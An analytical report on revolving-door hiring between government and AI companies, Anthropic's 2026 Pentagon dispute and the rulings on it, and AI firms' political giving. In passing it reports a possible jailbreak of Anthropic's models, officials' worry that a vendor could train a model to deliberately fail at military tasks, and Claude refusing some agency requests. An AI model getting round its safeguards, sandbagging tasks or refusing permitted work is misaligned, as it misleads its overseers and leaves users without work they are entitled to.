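Former officials bring in more money than other lobbyists. Between 1998 and 2008, those at lobbying firms each generated about $310,000 a year, compared with $170,000 for lobbyists who had never worked in the federal government. The difference could be due to their contacts, or to government offices hiring able people in the first place.

In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated these explanations by studying congressional staff who had become lobbyists. They measured how each lobbyist's revenue changed when the politician they had once worked for left Congress. When a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to work for them loses a contact in the Senate but keeps the same ability and knowledge of procedure. The researchers compared these lobbyists with other former staff from the same party and chamber whose old bosses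 were still in office.

When a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average. A typical former staffer worked on contracts worth $760,000 a year, so the loss came to about $182,000 a year. Revenue hadn't been falling before the senator left. It dropped within six months and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

The size of the loss depended on the politician's power. Lobbyists connected to a departing member of the Senate Finance Committee lost 36 percent, and those connected to a member of the Appropriations Committee lost 31 percent. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no clear loss when the senator sat on neither committee. Connections to House members also made no clear difference on average, except for members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. This pattern is consistent with clients paying for access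 to powerful people.

The study included only 88 lobbyists whose former boss in the Senate left office. They kept about three quarters of their revenue, so skill and other friendships could explain much of what they earned. The study shows that clients were willing to pay, but it has no direct evidence that they got favorable laws in return. Its findings may also apply less well to AI companies, because it covers former congressional staff at outside lobbying firms, whereas many of the companies' hires came from the executive branch and work in-house. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest that former agency staff may rely more on expertise than on contacts.

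Many of those hires may never appear in a lobbying report. The Congressional Research Service examined Cabinet department officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations and found that 92 percent had never registered as lobbyists, before or after their government service. Finding out where former officials went therefore requires looking up each person's career.

### Former Biden officials at AI companies

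The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who went to work in the AI industry. The group's August 12 newsletter gives totals for the three companies that hired the most.

| Company | Former senior Biden officials | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Sasha Baker, from the Defense Department and National Security Council; Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, from the office that subsidized chip factories |
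| Anthropic | 14 | Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, all from the National Security Council |
| Meta | 9 | Molly Montgomery, a deputy assistant secretary of state, now a director of public policy |

The group searched for former officials who work at AI companies or sit on their boards, judged their seniority by title and scope of work, and checked their histories against professional biographies and government records. Such searches miss people, so the counts are probably a little low. The total of 100 also depends on defining the industry broadly to include chipmakers, consultants and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI.

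The project isn't neutral, since it aims to persuade the next Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Anyone can check the names it lists, but its politics affect how it interprets them. For instance, it suggests that former defense officials could give OpenAI an advantage in winning contracts, which is plausible, but it doesn't trace any contract to a hire.

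The project also doesn't count the former officials who went to banks, law firms or drug companies. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so 100 people may not be many for an industry that has grown so fast. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some of the 100 who had planned to stay in government, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

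A company's decision to hire former Biden officials while it has to deal with Trump is hard to explain by connections alone. Most of the officials' old colleagues left office when Biden did, and the research on lobbyists suggests that a contact loses much of its value after leaving office. The companies may have wanted these people for their knowledge of export controls, intelligence or procurement, which remains useful under a new administration.

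Companies may also be hiring former officials to prepare for the next Democratic president, as the Revolving Door Project suspects. Control of Congress may matter too. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite work by Andrew Eggers showing that lobbyists who used to work in government get more business when their party controls the House or Senate.

No watchdog appears to have published a comparable count of Trump officials who have gone to AI companies, and many of the people it would cover are still in office. Public Citizen tracks Trump appointees with ties to industries they now oversee, but it highlights oil and cryptocurrency and gives no figure for AI. Individual cases include Dean Ball, a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026).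 But a handful of cases isn't enough to tell whether AI companies prefer one party's officials.

### Investors in the Trump White House

Under Trump, the more important movement has been from the industry into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and crypto czar. He co-wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversaw the legislative framework of March 2026, both of which promoted preempting state laws. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), which is hostile in tone, says his financial disclosure shows that he stood to gain a great deal from deregulation.

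Sacks served as a "special government employee", a status meant for temporary experts. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), such employees may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365, and private firms may pay them for that time. The Revolving Door Project notes that Sacks was still in the job well over 130 days after his appointment. That alone doesn't show he broke the rule, because the limit applies to days worked, not days since his appointment. In March 2026 he said his time in that status had run out. Reuters reported that he stepped down and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

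Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He left at the end of June and planned to start an outside institution that would keep influencing AI policy, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He has since set out to raise about $500 million for a fund that would invest in AI, according to three people cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. The post-employment rules limit whom former officials may contact, but they don't stop them from running a fund.

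Other people with industry ties have held posts. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was once chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, led the administration's cost-cutting effort until May 2025. The Revolving Door Project found that 12 of the 13 members of the science and technology council are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. One is Marc Andreessen, a main donor to Leading the Future. The council only gives advice, but its members can regularly present their views to the administration, while other donors have to pay lobbyists for that access.

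Sacks and Krishnan's influence on policy outlasted their departures. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing their work. Baasch had worked with both to promote preemption in Congress.

### Experts on loan to the Biden administration

Republicans had raised a similar complaint about the Biden administration's use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies temporarily borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The specialists usually stay on their home institution's payroll. Technology executives had helped pay for dozens of science jobs in the administration through this program, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

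In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies whether fellows borrowed from industry had done their work under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). The order had given the agencies a long list of tasks, and they reported finishing the required ones with only 150 new AI hires. Cruz suspected the fellows of "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". In his letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he named two of those funders, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

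*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the best-documented case, that of Ben Buchanan. Buchanan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and used the act to bring in Buchanan to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep those limits.

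The alleged conflict of interest is that the same donor, Moskovitz, backed both CSET and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

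Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The records support Buchanan on pay. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers covered it rather than Moskovitz. The foundation is also unlikely to have funded CSET to help Anthropic, which didn't exist when the grants began in 2019. Many people in Washington wanted chip controls for military reasons, and Anthropic had no product on the market until 2023.

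A weaker version of Cruz's complaint is harder to dismiss. The Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a donor can have influence without giving anyone orders. If one foundation pays for much of the research on a new subject, the government will tend to find its experts among the people that foundation chose. The same concern applies to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed fellows in government offices and think tanks. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that some fellows worked on policies that matter to the movement.

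### The need for people who understand AI

One defense of these job moves is that the government can't regulate or buy AI sensibly without people who understand it, and most of them work for AI companies or for research groups that rich technologists fund. Strict rules could keep experts out of government, as a Senate committee warned in 1977 in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues add that the prospect of a well-paid job afterward may attract able people to low-paid government posts.

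Research is mixed on whether the revolving door helps agencies. The Congressional Research Service cites some studies that found benefits in close relationships between regulators and industry, and others that found agencies run better when their leaders stay in their jobs and keep some distance from industry.

The defense works well for Buchanan, a professor on leave whose salary came from public funds, but it is less convincing for Sacks. The government may have needed his knowledge of the industry, but not his financial interest in it. Public Citizen found that officials with conflicts often keep their investments and promise to stay out of decisions that affect them. That can work when the investments touch only a small part of the job. It is hard to see how it could work for an AI czar with investments across the AI industry, because almost any important decision would affect them.

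Cruz's objection to outside money should also apply to special government employees, since private firms may pay them while they serve. The link between private wealth and public policy was more direct for Sacks, who had his own investments at stake, than for Buchanan, whose research center had a donor who had invested in Anthropic.

The government's need for AI expertise doesn't justify companies hiring its officials. When a National Security Council official joins OpenAI or Anthropic, the company learns more about the government, and the government loses someone who was learning about AI. The official may later return to government with a better understanding of the technology, but might also own shares in the company.

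## Have political ties damaged Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration?

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration broke down in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The refusal is the best-supported cause of the break. Anthropic's political donations and the former Biden officials it employs may have made the response harsher, but the evidence for that is mostly what officials said about the company.

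### The contract dispute

Until then, the government had seemed satisfied with Anthropic. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name.

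The military already worked under looser rules than Anthropic's other customers. For example, it could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But the rules had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

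Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses Claude than about the uses themselves.

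Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

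### Two posts and two designations

Trump used his social network to announce the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk.

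Hegseth also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a caterer at an army base from buying a Claude subscription. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order.

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, started dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or worries. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

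On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both on March 9, but had to file in two courts because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told that court in its brief that the designations rested on separate legal authority.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
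|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Exclude a supplier from covered information technology, including as a subcontractor |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
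| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Finding on motive | Retaliation for speech | Refusal of a contract term |

### Talks over Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

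Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around the same time. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a security risk six weeks earlier. Lin's temporary order of March 26 had already suspended Trump's ban, which left agencies free, but not obliged, to work with the company again.

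### The June export controls

The improvement in relations lasted about two months. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released more widely. The company then took both offline entirely.

The immediate cause of the controls was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that users might be able to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The controls came the next night, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. The administration had threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier, saying that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

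Anthropic and the administration disagree about almost every step. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first insisted that Amazon's report was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem, and said it had cut off the foreign customer, a global telecom company, without needing a threat.

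Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls. Axios describes the result as effectively a licensing regime that might later extend to other AI companies. Anthropic had asked for stricter government oversight of powerful models, but it is unlikely to have wanted controls like these, which were decided in about a day.

### The government's security argument

The Pentagon has a stronger case than Hegseth made it sound in his post. Suppose a commander plans an operation around an AI system, and the system declines a task halfway through. The military can't wait for a lawyer to interpret the contract, and suing the vendor afterward won't help the soldiers involved. On this view, the Pentagon should not rely on a supplier that claims a say in how the military uses its product.

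Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and trains it to follow a "constitution", a document of values the company wrote. By his account, the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

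Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave other reasons. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. He also argued that AI models are too opaque for the military to be sure what a vendor has put in them, so a vendor with strong moral objections to some operations could, in theory, train a future model to fail at them, and tests might not reveal it. The government told Lin that ending its own contracts wouldn't remove that risk, because Claude could still reach military systems through a subcontractor.

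Evidence in Lin's court undercut some of these claims. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or see what users type into it, and the government didn't dispute this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

Her account also makes the known incidents look less serious. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

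These answers don't resolve the worry about opaque models, but that worry isn't specific to Anthropic. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully inspect any of these models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company. A signed promise to allow all lawful uses might make a vendor seem more trustworthy, but it would not change how the vendor's model behaves.

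The government's argument is therefore a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. It hardly explains why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, similarly argued at the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

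### What the courts decided about motive

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, even if the company has no right to a government contract. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but disagreed about whether it did so because of that speech.

Lin ruled on August 27 that it was. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor", and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

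The most important evidence was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2 to justify the designation. He said the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. The causes he listed included Anthropic's contract terms, its questions about the military operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and that the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

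The government's next actions also made Lin doubt that it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Six weeks later, the White House was discussing Mythos with the company. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She also found that they had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not the kind of covert saboteur the 2010 law describes.

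The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon acted "because Anthropic refused to agree to a contract term". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage. Katsas based this on timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract in 2025. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating, and it acted only when the talks failed. Katsas acknowledged the "pungent" language of Hegseth's post but thought the post was fundamentally about the contract.

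Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorize the Pentagon's action. She therefore did not need to decide whether it was retaliation, so only two of the three judges rejected the free-speech claim. But in April all three had issued an order describing Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

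Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and a refusal to sign, so the timing of a punishment the next day doesn't show which of the two prompted it. Michael's memo suggests that both did, which makes the burden of proof important. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

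The courts were also judging different acts. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also had to consider Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as contract decisions. Anthropic might have lost its military work over the refusal in any case, and the wider measures may have been punishment for defying the administration in public. The rulings still conflict on the two designations, which Hegseth signed on the same day over the same dispute.

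The judges' backgrounds don't fully explain the split. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request. He noted that since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

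For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems under the 2018 law. Lin permanently blocked the designation under the 2010 law, though MeriTalk notes that she left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means. She also ruled that most of the agencies Anthropic sued had cut it off unlawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

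*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing in Lin's court, mentions a defense bill in Congress that would forbid designating an American company for declining contract terms. If the bill became law, it would remove the Pentagon's main reason for designating Anthropic.

### Contract terms, policy or personality

The contract best explains the timing of the break. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI vendor, whatever its politics, and he carried out his threat at the deadline he had set for Anthropic. He called the company's conduct a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the government. But the contract doesn't explain why the response was so severe. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government could have ended the relationship quietly.

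Disagreement over AI regulation doesn't explain the timing of Anthropic's exclusion well. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, the same month that the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws that Anthropic had opposed. When Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture that October, the Pentagon was still trying to expand its use of Claude. The D.C. Circuit specifically rejected the claim that Anthropic's support for regulation led to its exclusion. Lin did find that policy disagreement mattered, but that disagreement was about the military's use of AI, which was also the subject of the contract.

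Officials have been most willing to blame personal friction for the strained relations. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". In a separate Axios article, an unnamed source called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for Anthropic. That would help explain why one part of the government was discussing Mythos with the company while another was fighting the company in court.

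But these sources are anonymous, and the administration benefits from blaming Anthropic's manners for a decision that a federal judge called retaliation. The written record of the contract talks is also polite. Lin describes the private negotiations as consistently respectful, and Michael still hoped for a deal after his department had designated the company. Friction better explains the June dispute, when officials felt that Anthropic had brushed off a warning and they acted within about a day. A White House official said that this dispute was "completely unrelated" to the Pentagon's. Different departments handled the two disputes, which gives the claim some support.

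### Donors and Democratic hires

The first evidence of a partisan motive is what officials said. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth mocked the company's connection to effective altruism. In March, after both men had announced their decisions, Sacks posted about the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff. In June, officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, an official Trump had fired, then praised the expert.

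Amodei also thought politics was involved. In an internal memo of February 27, which the press published on March 4, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. His belief doesn't establish officials' motives. The memo also seems not to have contributed to the designations, since nothing suggests that the government had seen it when Hegseth signed them.

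Anthropic's best-known political gift, its first $20 million for Public First Action, can't have started the dispute with the Pentagon. The company announced the gift on February 12, months after the Pentagon had demanded the contract change. But the announcement came less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, and the gift might have made officials less willing to compromise. When Lin explained why she found retaliation, she relied on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, not on its donations or hires.

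The administration removed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, after four days. His removal suggests that a connection to the company could hurt a person's chances in government, but it doesn't show whether officials objected to Anthropic's politics or to the company itself. A possible conflict of interest was also a reason for caution, because CAISI tests the models of companies like Anthropic and Burns had recently worked there.

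A good test would compare Anthropic with a vendor that refused the same contract term but had no Democratic connections. No such vendor is known, and Hegseth told Amodei that no other vendor had raised these objections. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the administration's anger was about the refusal and how much was about the company itself.

### Anthropic's Republican outreach

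Anthropic's attempts to win over Republicans are a rougher test of whether party ties were the main problem. If they were, Republican ties should have helped, but Trump banned the company's products two weeks after Chris Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House, joined its board. Anthropic also recruited other Republicans and hired the Trump-linked firm Ballard Partners, and its employee-funded PAC has given to slightly more Republicans than Democrats.

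Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association on May 6. The donation may have earned it some goodwill in the party, but state attorneys general don't control Pentagon contracts or export rules. The export controls followed about five weeks later.

The outreach may still have helped, since lobbyists could have arranged meetings or softened decisions without leaving a public record, and one board member was unlikely to undo years of association with Democrats. But relations improved most clearly in April, when Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that the government both wanted to use and feared. They got worse in June, when officials thought the company was being careless with it. In both months, the administration seems to have reacted more to Mythos than to anyone Anthropic had hired.

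The White House has continued to work with Anthropic. On December 3 it named Anthropic as one of six companies that had agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was still in force then.

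## Have closer ties to the administration helped other AI companies?

Anthropic's main rivals, or the people who run them, gave far more to President Trump's causes than Anthropic did, and none suffered a government-wide ban. The donations may have helped get officials to listen to them. It is harder to show that the money bought particular decisions, because companies that gave the same amount fared differently and federal agencies still pursued some of the donors' companies.

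### What the companies gave

Companies may give unlimited amounts of their own money to an inaugural committee. Trump's second inauguration raised a record $239 million, compared with $107 million for his first, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). A later filing, the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), puts the total at $240.6 million after refunds. It lists $1 million from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, $1 million from Amazon and $50,000 from Anthropic.

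Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million, the same amount Meta had pledged, Gaby Del Valle reported in The Verge. Nvidia also gave $1 million, according to the Texas television station KVIA. GZERO Media includes OpenAI among the corporate donors, but the committee recorded that gift under Altman's name.

GZERO Media notes that many companies announced their gifts months before they had to report them, whereas in 2017 many had tried to keep their distance from Trump. They apparently wanted him to notice the gifts. Del Valle suggests that Google hoped to win over a president who had threatened to break it up or shut it down.

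The largest AI-related gift to a Trump committee after he took office went to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that the super PAC raised $102 million in the second half of 2025. The Brockmans gave about a quarter of that.

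NOTUS reports that Elon Musk gave MAGA Inc. only $5 million, on June 27, 2025, but he spent far more elsewhere. Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026) cites an estimate that he spent $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to support Trump and other Republicans. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he had given almost $71 million for the midterms. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that his midterm giving had passed $400 million by Election Day.

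Meta also paid $25 million, and Google's YouTube $24.5 million, to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought after they suspended his accounts in 2021. These payments were far larger than the companies' inaugural donations, although they were settlements rather than gifts.

| Company | Gifts from the company or its leaders | What went its way | What went against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million to the inauguration, $25 million to MAGA Inc. | Two Pentagon agreements | FTC demands in 2025 and 2026 |
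| Google | $1 million to the inauguration | A Pentagon agreement | Justice Department sought the sale of its Chrome browser |
| Meta | $1 million to the inauguration | A part in White House talks on testing | An antitrust trial |
| Nvidia | $1 million to the inauguration | Permission to sell better chips to China | Export limits in April 2025 |
| Musk's companies | About $290 million in 2024 and over $400 million in 2026, mainly to Republican causes | A government post for Musk, a Pentagon agreement | Loss of tax credits for electric cars |
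| Anthropic | $50,000 to the inauguration, $250,000 to Republican attorneys general | A Pentagon agreement | Trump's ban, two designations, export controls |

The four companies tied to $1 million inaugural gifts fared differently even before the Brockmans gave more, so the inaugural money seems more likely to have bought access than any particular favor.

### Why give to MAGA Inc.?

The Constitution bars Trump from running for president again, so a gift to MAGA Inc. can't help reelect him. In *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (2026), Crosby and Sims quote him as saying of the group's funds, "This is my money that I control", and point out that the law forbids him to control them. Donors who believe him would see a gift to the group as a favor to the president himself.

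MAGA Inc. was a poor way to elect a friendly Congress. Its post-election filing shows that it spent $471 million between January and late November 2026, but only $42 million (9 percent) on independent expenditures. PaidForPolitics calculates in *Who funds MAGA INC.?* that 1 percent of the group's general-election money in decided races backed the winner. The group's largest effort, $30.1 million against the Texas Democrat James Talarico, failed.

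The Brennan Center found that 96 percent of the group's money came from donors of $1 million or more, many of whom stood to benefit from Trump's policies. Crosby and Sims see a pattern in several cases with striking timing, though they caution that correlation isn't causation. In one case, the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million, its executives met Trump two days later, and within a week the government let the company sell fruit-flavored vapes.

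Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, gave $1 million in December 2024, and Palantir won a $30 million contract from Immigration and Customs Enforcement the following April. But Palantir had worked for that agency for years, so it might well have won the contract without the donation.

### What the Brockmans could have bought

The administration had promised most of what OpenAI wanted before the Brockmans gave anything. In January 2025, Trump revoked several of President Biden's AI directives. On July 23, he released his AI Action Plan and signed three related orders, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes. The orders sped up data center construction, promoted exports of American AI, and required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality.

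If the gift influenced any decision, it was most likely the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which came three months later. The July plan had already called for withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, but it also said that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws, so the order went further. But White House advisers had their own reasons for wanting to go further. The order also wasn't a special favor to OpenAI, since every developer subject to state laws would gain if it succeeded. Faster permits for data centers weren't a special favor either, since Anthropic had also requested them, according to the Revolving Door Project.

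A donor can also pay to keep a policy in place or to thank a politician for adopting it. Brockman told Wired that his giving is about AI policy, not party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. His largest earlier gift, $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, supports that account. But it does little to rebut his critics, who suspect he gave the money because he wanted something from the government on AI.

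### Pentagon contracts

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. The maximum was the same for Anthropic, which had given the inauguration one-twentieth of what Altman gave, and for xAI, even though Musk had recently quarreled with Trump in public. At that stage, the Pentagon seems to have wanted access to every leading model.

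OpenAI's second agreement suggests more strongly that closer ties helped. On February 27, 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI accepted a clause that Anthropic had refused, which allowed all lawful uses. It said the agreement still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

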